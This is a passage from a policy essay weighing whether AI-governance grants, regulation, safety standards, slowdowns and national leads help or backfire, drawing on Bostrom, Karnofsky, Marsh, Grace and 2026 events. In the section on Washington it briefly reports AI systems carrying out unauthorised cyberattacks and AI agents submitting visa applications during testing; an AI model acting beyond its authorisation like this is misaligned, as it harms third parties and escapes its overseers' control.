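They also point out that estimating a project's effect typically involves multiplying many independent quantities, which tends to produce results that differ by orders of magnitude. This explains why some projects have far larger effects than others. But because a product of positive numbers is never negative, it explains extreme harms only if at least one of the quantities can be negative. That is plausible in AI governance, where a rule could raise or lower the safety standards of whichever developers end up in the lead.

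Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that anyone who has not researched a project should be unsure of its effect across many orders of magnitude, which puts the burden of proof on people who rule out extreme outcomes. Their argument is a good reason to look for severe harms, but it doesn't show how likely those harms are.

If harms do have a heavy tail, a type of project can be harmful overall even when almost every example of it helps. For example, if a type of grant produces 10 units of value 99% of the time and destroys 2,000 units the other 1%, each grant destroys about 10 units on average. Yet a funder who made 30 of these grants would have a 74% chance of never seeing a disaster, and would probably conclude that the programme was working well. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore reject approximating the value of a whole class of projects by the value of its best member, a shortcut they attribute to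 MacAskill.

Heavy-tailed harms also weaken Open Philanthropy's comparison of hits-based giving to venture capital. An investor in a failed start-up usually loses no more than the investment, while a grant can do damage far beyond its cost. Suppose a funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit and a 2% chance of a disaster. The funder then has an 88% chance of at least one hit and a 33% chance of at least one disaster. If a disaster is more than five times as large as a hit, the funder would do better to make none of these grants.

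This doesn't make long shots a bad idea in general, but a funder who backs them has to look for possible disasters as carefully as for possible successes. Open Philanthropy's 2016 post recommended considering how much damage a misguided project could do. The revised version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, acknowledges that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome and says the funder looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. The funder also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

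Each disappointment Coefficient Giving describes there is a project that achieved less than it hoped. For instance, research on gene drives against malaria has not yet saved lives, and Congress or other authorities never approved most of the pandemic funding that Coefficient Giving's grantees sought. Failures like these are fairly easy to notice, but if a grant helped pass a law that made a catastrophe more likely, the funder might not find out for decades.

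Heavy-tailed harms also create opportunities. Persuading someone not to launch a disastrous project does as much good as the project would have done harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that preventing harmful projects can sometimes be the best use of an altruist's effort.

### When any one funder can go ahead

A funder can estimate the risk of harm carefully and still be part of a group that backs too many harmful projects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when each of several well-meaning people can act without the others' consent. Suppose five funders independently assess a project that would do harm, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 67%. For N funders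 who each have a chance m of making this mistake, the chance that at least one funds the project is 1 − (1 − m)^N.

Random errors are enough to cause the problem in this example, even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic funder decides what happens. As a group of independent judges grows, their average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while their highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

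Funders who look for neglected projects are especially exposed to this problem, since a project may be neglected because others examined it and rejected it. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that a funder with a superficial understanding of a field risks favouring projects that others rejected for good reasons.

The 67% figure assumes that the funders make independent mistakes. Funders in a small field often share advisers and read the same research. If all five always reached the same verdict, the harmful project would have only a 20% chance of going ahead, but five approvals would be no better evidence than one.

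Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the curse with a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This takes time, can spread dangerous information and may not produce agreement, as the veterans of AI governance found after hundreds of hours of discussion.

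Funders can also adjust their own estimates without talking to one another. Each asks how good the project would look if everyone else thought it was bad. A careful bidder at an auction similarly bids less because winning would suggest that the other bidders saw less value in the item. In one version of the model, where a typical error in judging a project is 1, the only potential actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two potential actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

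A third remedy is to defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when participants in a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

How much deference is useful depends on the decision rule. Suppose each of the five funders also has a 20% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one. The rules then compare as follows:

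| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can go ahead | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic funder decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Majority voting keeps both kinds of mistake fairly rare, whereas each of the other rules nearly eliminates one kind and makes the other very common. In Bostrom and colleagues' own five-person model, majority voting did almost as well as the group would have done if its members had known each project's true value.

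It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act can leave out people who might have gained that ability but didn't because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI governance, someone who expects regulation to do harm is unlikely to build an organisation that funds it. A vote among existing funders would therefore miss some of the people most likely to object.

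The main objection to this deference is that it would also have stopped many people who turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War to the press, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done more good than harm historically, by offsetting a tendency to defer too much to authority.

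*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that this tendency is still strong. Dissenters can lose funding and promotion, and finding a better way to do something is already hard, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The post recommends arguing against a project by identifying the specific harm it would do. Coefficient Giving has a similar worry about its own decisions, so it does not require consensus, which tends to filter out unusual ideas.

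A commenter on the post adds that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good. If one funder wants the United States to lead in AI and another wants no country to lead, they may disagree because their values differ. In that case, a majority vote would only show which values are more popular.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) suggests that extra caution is more important where society has no later safeguards to catch dangers. By contrast, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further development, because many later stages of testing exist to catch problems. Armstrong includes rare but extreme disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies among the cases that need extra caution, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

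On this view, a funder needs less agreement from others to pay for a draft law that legislators can debate and amend than to publish dangerous information that nobody can take back. But the legislators are a weaker safeguard if they rely on the same few experts who advised the funder.

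## How government attention and safety standards can help or harm

Anyone who estimates the chance that a goal will backfire needs to explain how it could. Longtermists have long argued about three goals in particular: more government attention to advanced AI, tighter regulation, and faster adoption of safety standards. A safety standard is a detailed requirement for how developers build or release AI systems, such as which tests they run first. Companies can adopt one voluntarily or be required to by law. The three goals can go wrong in different ways, but they often advance together because officials who pay attention to AI tend to write rules for it, and those rules need standards to refer to.

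### Attention as a route to oversight

The case for more attention starts from how little officials understand. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the research group AI Futures, wrote that as of 2025 only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government knew what was going on. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

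If that changes, Marsh expects officials who believe AGI could arrive within a few years to become willing to hire people who understand how companies train models and where the chips come from. Those advisers would find out what the companies are building, much of it in secret. The government could then set rules or open negotiations before a crisis instead of during one.

Some preparations also take a long time. The United States and China would each need to know roughly where the other's advanced chips are before they could trust a treaty limiting AI training, and this gets harder as factories produce more chips. Marsh wants the US government to start a registry of chips and their owners now. He also wants it to pay for equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, so that a treaty would not require anyone to unplug valuable machines. He proposes that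 Congress set up a small joint committee, perhaps for two years, with expert staff and the power to summon company leaders.

For this route to dominate, officials have to gain the expertise before they make the important decisions, and they have to use it to reduce danger rather than to win a race. Marsh's own scheme, which sorts possible futures into four plans, shows how much depends on the second condition. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the US government takes charge without a treaty, builds a lead of at least a year and uses that lead for safety research. Companies are in control in Plans C and D, with some concern for safety in Plan C and very little in Plan D.

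More government attention makes both A and B more likely. Marsh thinks B is safer than C or D, but he calls the race with China that it involves "pretty terrible" because it could end in war, a hasty handover of control to AI systems, or one country imposing its will on the rest. Someone who thinks a race between governments is more dangerous than a race between companies should therefore see government attention as harmful unless a treaty is likely to follow. This is why Marsh pairs government attention with preparing to negotiate.

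### Attention as a route to racing and bad decisions

Holden Karnofsky was warier. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), he wrote that governments could eventually play crucial roles but that he was "honestly nervous" about most ways they could get involved at the time. He thought people still knew very little about the situations governments would face. He also thought governments find it harder than companies to drop rules and projects that no longer make sense, so he preferred that they keep their options open.

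Karnofsky still worried about how officials would understand the problem. He distinguishes a "competition frame", in which the danger is that another country builds powerful AI first, from a "caution frame", in which the danger is that AI harms everyone, so rivals have reason to cooperate. He has some sympathy with both, but he feared governments would be far too receptive to the competition frame and not receptive enough to the caution frame.

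Drawing a government's attention to AI can backfire. Suppose an advocate persuades a minister that AI could transform the world. The minister concludes that their country must have it first and funds work to make AI more capable. Rival governments notice and do the same, which leaves developers in every country less time to test what they build. This could happen even if the advocate talked mostly about safety, if the minister remembers how powerful AI could be but forgets that it could be dangerous.

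Karnofsky adds in a footnote that attempts to promote sensible action on AI raise its profile compared with other issues. He writes that even a very influential person finds it much harder to predict what a government will do as a result than what a company will do. A funder who pays for safety briefings cannot control what officials do once they are interested.

Government attention can also give defence and intelligence agencies control over AI policy. These agencies have large budgets and a mandate to prepare for the worst, and the measures they know best can look threatening to other countries. Marsh gives the example of preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres. This might help the United States gain a lead that it could use to bargain for a treaty, but it might also provoke a preventive attack. The harm from militarisation would outweigh the benefits of oversight only if these agencies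 shaped policy before civilian safety experts gained influence, and if rivals responded in kind rather than backing down.

Even without rivalry, governments can act on poor advice. Marsh lists several ways hiring could go wrong: low pay, political loyalty tests, managers who don't understand AI, and applicants who want power or want to build superintelligence whatever the risk. He concedes that adding talent to the federal government could do net harm by helping bad regulation pass or helping the executive branch seize control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks that the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. Both judgements are about one country, and the first would be much less reassuring in a country with weaker courts and legislatures.

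Karnofsky recommends ways for governments to gain the expertise without making the early commitments. He advises them to avoid premature action, including more research on making AI more capable, and to hire and educate people who take both frames seriously. His main concrete suggestion is to gather intelligence on AI in other countries. Good intelligence removes a reason to race if rivals are far behind, but gives governments one if they are close. He also sees relatively little risk in helping AI companies protect their secrets, building relationships with leading researchers, and funding AI alignment research through science and defence agencies. These steps still require officials to take an interest in AI, so they reduce the risk he describes but don't remove it.

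### "Unimportant" is a different objection from "harmful"

Muehlhauser told his critic in 2021 that some longtermists who doubted the value of making governments smarter about AI thought it was unimportant rather than harmful.

Funders should argue against work to inform officials if they expect informed officials to start a race. If they only think informed officials will make little difference, they should spend their money elsewhere but have no reason to oppose people who want to do the work.

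Evidence that governments will be decisive counters the objection that their attention to AI is unimportant, but makes the objection that it is harmful more worrying. Better-informed officials matter little if companies make all the important decisions. They matter a great deal if governments can license, seize or shut down AI projects, but a government with that much power can also do serious damage.

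### What Washington did with its attention

The White House (2024) reported that the US government had hired more than 200 people through its AI "talent surge." In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked the executive order behind much of his predecessor's AI policy. The expertise officials build under one president serves the priorities of the next, which is one reason Marsh prefers to build it in Congress.

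By late 2026, American politicians were paying attention to AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in that month's elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than two dozen members of the House joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) links the growing alarm to AI systems that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It is therefore hard to credit or blame longtermist advocates for the attention, but we can still examine what officials did with it.

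Karnofsky's prediction that AI would be framed as a competition came true in statements by Trump and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. When Trump signed a safety accord with AI companies in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Clayton, who heads the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy, named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said the United States needed to stay ahead of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

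Yet the same task force is also working on oversight. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Clayton wants AI companies to take responsibility for their systems' actions, and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems. At least at this stage, competition and oversight are compatible, because an official who fears losing a race can still want to know when a company loses control of its software.

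Chip policy was less consistent than either frame suggests. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A government focused only on winning the race, or only on slowing it, would be unlikely to have approved them. The episode fits Karnofsky's warning that outsiders can't easily predict what a government will do with its interest in AI.

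It is too early to tell whether the task force will lead to militarisation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its members include the defence secretary and that one of its vice chairs is a senior Pentagon research official. But another vice chair runs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. The membership shows whose views will be heard but doesn't settle what the group will decide. The group has 120 days from its creation to report on matters ranging from cybersecurity and civil liberties to the effects of excessive regulation.

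Marsh's proposal for a joint committee faces opposition from some incoming House committee leaders, who want to protect their own jurisdictions and have lobbied against a special AI panel. More attention to AI can make an expert committee harder to set up, because existing committees want to handle the subject themselves.

### Regulation and the risk of moving development abroad

In a 2020 Open Philanthropy post, Muehlhauser left open whether tighter American and European rules would do more to reduce risk or to help less careful states.

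Regulation could help by requiring developers to test powerful models, report failures or obtain a licence. Some developers would then find dangers they would otherwise have missed, or delay a release they would otherwise have rushed, and officials would learn enough to step in when a developer fails to act. In his 2023 list, Muehlhauser compared compulsory incident reports with those in aviation, where regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes. He thought regulators could keep many reports confidential. He also wanted large computing clusters to have a way to shut down quickly, and noted that the lack of an off switch had worsened a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg.

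Rules like these help only if the tests can detect the important dangers, the regulator can tell when a company is cheating, and companies would not have taken the same steps anyway. Otherwise, they add cost without much safety.

The harm Muehlhauser asked about could arise in two ways. Companies might move their largest projects to a country with looser rules, or the rules might slow domestic companies enough for foreign rivals to overtake them. Moving is difficult for a developer that depends on huge data centres, specialised staff and local investors, and it is pointless if the rules apply to anyone who sells in the regulated market. Foreign rivals can overtake domestic companies only if they are close enough to catch up.

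A simple model shows how large the shift would have to be. Suppose that without new rules a domestic company would certainly be the first to build transformative AI, with a probability r₀ of causing a catastrophe. The rules cut this risk to r₁, but they also create a probability s that a foreign developer gets there first, with a higher risk r₂. The rules then make the world safer as long as

s < (r₀ − r₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

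To take invented figures, if rules cut the domestic risk from 10% to 6% and a foreign developer's risk is 20%, the rules reduce overall risk unless the chance of a foreign developer getting there first reaches about 29%. If the foreign developer's risk is 40%, that limit falls to about 12%. Regulation can therefore reduce risk even if some development moves abroad, but how much can move before regulation becomes harmful depends on how much more dangerous the foreign developers are.

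Regulation can also spread to other countries. Muehlhauser suggested that the United States could adopt an effective policy first and then persuade other influential countries to follow, as he thought it had done with its October 2022 chip export controls. In the model, this would lower r₂ as well as r₁. This effect would dominate only if other governments thought the rules were worth copying, or depended on American chips or customers enough to go along.

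Events in 2025 and 2026 did little to test either prediction, because the strictest rules mostly did not take effect. The European Union postponed the duties that its AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These duties concern how people use AI more than where companies train the most capable models, so even on the original schedule they would have provided little evidence about whether regulation makes frontier developers move. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI in December 2026. California's 2025 law mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which gives them little reason to leave the state. Nobody yet knows whether a demanding licensing law would drive development abroad.

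### The backlash against state laws

The clearest reaction to regulation came from the US federal government, which repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. States had passed these laws while Congress had not, and companies complained about having to follow different rules in each state. If Congress responded to the complaints by banning state rules and passing weaker ones, the public could in principle have less protection than if no state had acted.

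The table lists the main federal steps. It draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), its companion article *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| Date | Federal step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
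| July 2025 | Senate vote, 99 to 1 | Removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Set up a task force to challenge state laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funding |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House bill | Would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of four leading developers twice a year |
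| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Would treat state laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Would override weaker state laws and keep stronger ones |

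The predicted backlash occurred, but by December 2026 it had not produced a federal statute that overrode the states. The November proposal would instead make the federal rules a minimum, or "floor". If a state required two audits a year and the federal law required one, the state's rule would survive under a floor, but the original bill could override it. A clause of a few words can determine whether a federal safety law adds to existing protection or removes some of it. A floor also leaves open who decides whether a state law is more protective, which is hard to judge when one law requires stricter audits and the other requires faster incident reports.

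Colorado is the best example of a state weakening its AI law under pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. By contrast, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, asked him to veto it.

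CCIA says a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist attributes to faster AI adoption. The association relies on its own assumptions and counts faster adoption purely as a gain. A longtermist who is unsure whether faster AI progress is good could therefore accept every figure and still not know whether the policy would help.

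### Adopting safety standards early

Safety standards can help before any law exists. If developers let outsiders check their safeguards, the checks give auditors experience and reveal weaknesses in the tests, and legislators can later require something that people have already tried. A shared standard can also protect a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. This works only if companies change what they do and someone revises the standard as its weaknesses appear.

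The voluntary accord that Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026 is an unusually direct test of early adoption. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to supervise them all. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to appoint the team and the auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If they meet these dates, the process will have taken about four months, whereas Congress had debated audits for much longer without requiring any.

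The speed left gaps in the accord, which does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. Two companies could therefore both report passing an audit even if one auditor had spent months trying to break the safeguards and the other had read a policy document. If customers and legislators treated the two results as equal, the accord would reassure them without improving safety much.

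Critics also fear that voluntary standards reduce the pressure for binding law. That had not happened in Congress by December 2026. Lawmakers were circulating proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, though Associated Press found no consensus on which to include in a final bill. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. The White House's position is less clear. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets the accord's emphasis on self-policing as a move away from government examination.

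### Weak, outdated and captured standards

Even a good standard can become obsolete. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Computing is easier to measure than danger, but engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing. A threshold that covers every dangerous model today could miss some in a few years, much as ordinary computers overtook the limits set by American export controls in the 1990s.

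Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar objection to a proposed three-year limit on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He thinks states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from. His argument is strongest if the first federal standard is weak, because a freeze would stop states from correcting it, and weaker if the standard is good and regulators can update it without a new law.

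Karnofsky expected governments to have trouble getting rid of outdated rules, but so far the opposite problem has been more visible. A new president discarded his predecessor's AI order, Colorado replaced its law within about two years, and the European Union postponed its duties. All three changes loosened or delayed requirements, so they somewhat ease the fear that needless burdens will last forever but do very little for people who worry that weak standards will stay weak. Executive orders are also easier to undo than statutes, and Congress had not yet passed the kind of statute that would properly test Karnofsky's prediction.

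Large companies can capture standards by supporting requirements that they already meet but smaller rivals cannot afford. This mainly reduces competition. It could make oversight easier by leaving fewer developers to watch, but it would also concentrate power in those that remain. Large companies can also use their expertise and access to regulators to keep their own requirements weak. This threatens safety more directly, and it becomes more likely when regulators depend on companies to explain how the technology works.

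In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that foreign policy specialists surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, named capture among their top worries. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI by 2035. These answers are forecasts, and the events of 2025 and 2026 only partly support them. The accord lets companies write the standards that their own auditors will apply, which is how capture of the second kind would begin. But the technology industry lost the Senate vote on state laws by 99 to 1 and failed to stop the Connecticut law. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would also spare small developers. Capture looks more plausible for voluntary standards than for legislation, where companies have opponents who can outvote them.

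A standard can have mixed effects even if it is strict, up to date and free of company influence. Karnofsky considered better information security fairly low-risk, and Muehlhauser wanted the law to require it. Marsh is less sure about security strong enough to keep out foreign states. It would greatly reduce the theft of AI models, but outsiders would see less of what a company was doing, so a rapid and dangerous advance could happen in secret. He adds that companies have less reason to push ahead if they expect rivals to steal their models quickly, so preventing theft could encourage racing. The strictest security standard would therefore help if theft is more dangerous than secrecy and racing, but could otherwise do harm.

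## How the pace of AI development and national leads can help or harm

Strong information security makes it harder for rivals to catch up with the leading AI developers. Whether that is good depends on whether a clear leader makes the world safer, and on how fast that leader should develop AI. Longtermists have argued about both questions for years, because changing the speed of AI progress or preserving one country's or company's lead could either prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely.

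### What faster progress could do

Faster economic growth might make politics easier, but it would also leave less time for safety work, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy was unsure which effect would be larger. The political benefit can be larger only if growth improves politics before transformative AI arrives. That seems unlikely if AI drives the growth, because AI that speeds up a whole economy is already close to transformative. The loss of time is a more direct effect, but it matters only if people would have used the time well.

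Nick Beckstead gave another reason for speed in 2015, which Grace (2022) quotes in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Advanced AI might help prevent other global catastrophes, so the sooner it arrives safely, the less time the world spends exposed to them. As an invented example, suppose these other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year until advanced AI removes the danger. A year's delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. Delay prevents five times as much risk as it adds if a year of safety work cuts the risk from AI itself by 0.5 points, but it adds twice as much as it prevents if the work cuts that risk by only 0.05 points. Whether delay reduces overall risk therefore depends heavily on how much a year of preparation achieves.

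Delay also harms people alive now. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. A longtermist can regret such deaths and still favour delay for the sake of the long-run future, while someone concerned mainly with people living today could accept the same forecasts and want to go faster.

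### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thought that people worried about extinction had put enormous effort into making advanced AI safe while dismissing the more obvious idea of delaying it. Her idea of slowing AI included reducing the general speed of progress, moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting some kinds of work until people had good reason to think it safe. She had no strong view on any particular measure, but she argued that the first guess about whether to try slowing AI should be "probably", and that people had given the idea too little thought.

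Grace lists technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy, in reply to the common objection that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. That ban shows that restraint can be strong, but also that it can do great harm. Countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies, sometimes without a treaty. Most of her examples offer a country less military or commercial advantage than AI might, so restraint could be harder to achieve with AI.

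Grace suspected that even a huge effort might delay advanced AI by only a couple of years, but she thought this could be well worth it. Safety researchers and policy staff would get more done. Relations between rival governments might improve, and the public might change its mind quickly, as it did about the pandemic in February 2020. A short delay could therefore lead to a longer one.

She also argues that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules often slow things down. This is persuasive if the only aim is to slow progress overall, but less so if clumsy rules hold back careful companies more than careless ones or get in the way of safety research.

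### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

If developers stop training larger models while chip factories keep running, unused computing power accumulates, which researchers call an overhang. When the pause ends, a developer could make years of progress in one step. For example, if the available computing power quadruples every year, the first training run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last run before the pause. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from, and one developer might get far ahead of the others. Grace accepts that smoother progress is probably safer for such reasons.

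The severity of the problem depends on what the slowdown restricts. A limit on chip production leaves no stockpile of chips, and a long limit on training would at least reduce the orders that pay for new factories. Officials could also lift a training limit in stages, so that developers increase computing power 16-fold over several models instead of one.

Research ideas are harder to restrict than chips. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that when Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model in November 2026, it let smaller-scale research continue, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up some of the delay. A short pause by one company will probably be partly offset in this way.

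### Whether careful developers lose ground

A slowdown that restrains only careful developers could let careless ones build transformative AI first. Grace replies that this objection assumes an arms race, and that AI may be a different game. In her version of an arms race, two players each have ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds when the other doesn't takes everything the other owns. She then adds a chance that building destroys both players' wealth, no matter who builds. The table shows what one player gains or loses.

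| Chance that building destroys everything | Both build | Only the rival builds | Only this player builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

A player always does better to build if building carries no risk of destruction, and to hold back if destruction is certain. With Grace's figures, when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

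Grace made up these figures, and she notes that human extinction would be far worse than losing ten units. If each player would instead lose 1,000 units from destruction, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 0.9%, so even a small risk gives both players a reason to keep an agreement to hold back. But the upper limit stays at 90%, so in this model the larger loss doesn't give a player more reason to stop alone. Once a rival is building, both players already face the danger, and a player who holds back only gives up the chance to win.

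In this model, a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful if racing makes both builders careless. Grace therefore also tried a version in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and one player's safety research partly protects the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to waste or abuse a victory. The careful player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it will then certainly lose the race, because half the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival.

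That result would change if the rival ignored the research. Grace stresses that her models are crude and that plausible figures can support either speed or caution. She shows that a rival's existence doesn't automatically justify going faster, but not that a careful developer should slow down alone.

### Whether safety research needs advanced models

Some people accept that developers should slow down eventually, but think they should wait. If safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, a developer that can delay only for a limited time should save the delay for later. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment risks was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.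 He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This is an argument about when to slow down, and it applies mainly to technical research, because diplomats and legislators can use extra time however advanced the models are. Waiting is also risky, because the period in which models are advanced enough to study but not yet very dangerous may be short. By September 2026 Amodei believed that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors, which would make that period even shorter. Grace found the argument for waiting plausible but thought it could go either way, and she knew of no decisive analysis.

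### What a lead can buy

A developer whose rivals are far behind can stop to fix a problem and still be first. If the nearest rival is seven months behind, the leader can in principle spend most of that time on safety, but if the gap is two weeks, any pause would probably lose the lead. A lead reduces risk only if the leader notices the danger, knows what to do with the time and is willing to use it. Grace doubts that good intentions count for much without that knowledge, because if nobody knows how to give a superhuman system acceptable values, it makes little difference who turns it on.

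Trying to gain a lead can also start the kind of race between governments that Karnofsky feared. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* reports that in November 2024 a US government commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China. Two months later, Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Chinese officials who read those statements would have little reason to expect the United States to use its lead to be cautious.

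People also want a national lead in AI for reasons other than safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the country ahead in AI would shape the global order, including whether AI promotes democracy or repression. This benefit conflicts with using a lead for safety, because a country that gives up some of its lead to be more cautious has less left to influence the rest of the world.

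AI companies face a similar conflict. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the idea that a careful and successful company leads its competitors to adopt better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but as the company's CEO he is not a neutral judge.

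In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are nowhere near good enough. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can raise standards without being first. If that is right, a company could give up some of its lead, and so speed up AI development less, while keeping much of its good influence.

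### Export controls on advanced chips

A government can preserve its country's lead by slowing rivals instead of speeding up its own companies. The United States has tried this since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls could reduce risk if they leave China short of computing power, the shortage keeps Chinese models behind, and the United States then uses its lead to be more careful.

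Chinese developers are short of computing power. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that the leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Export controls are only part of the reason. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also points to Chinese labs' limited capital. Smugglers evade the controls, and when American officials blacklist one network, new front companies soon replace it. The US government has wavered on the controls too, approving chip sales to Chinese buyers.

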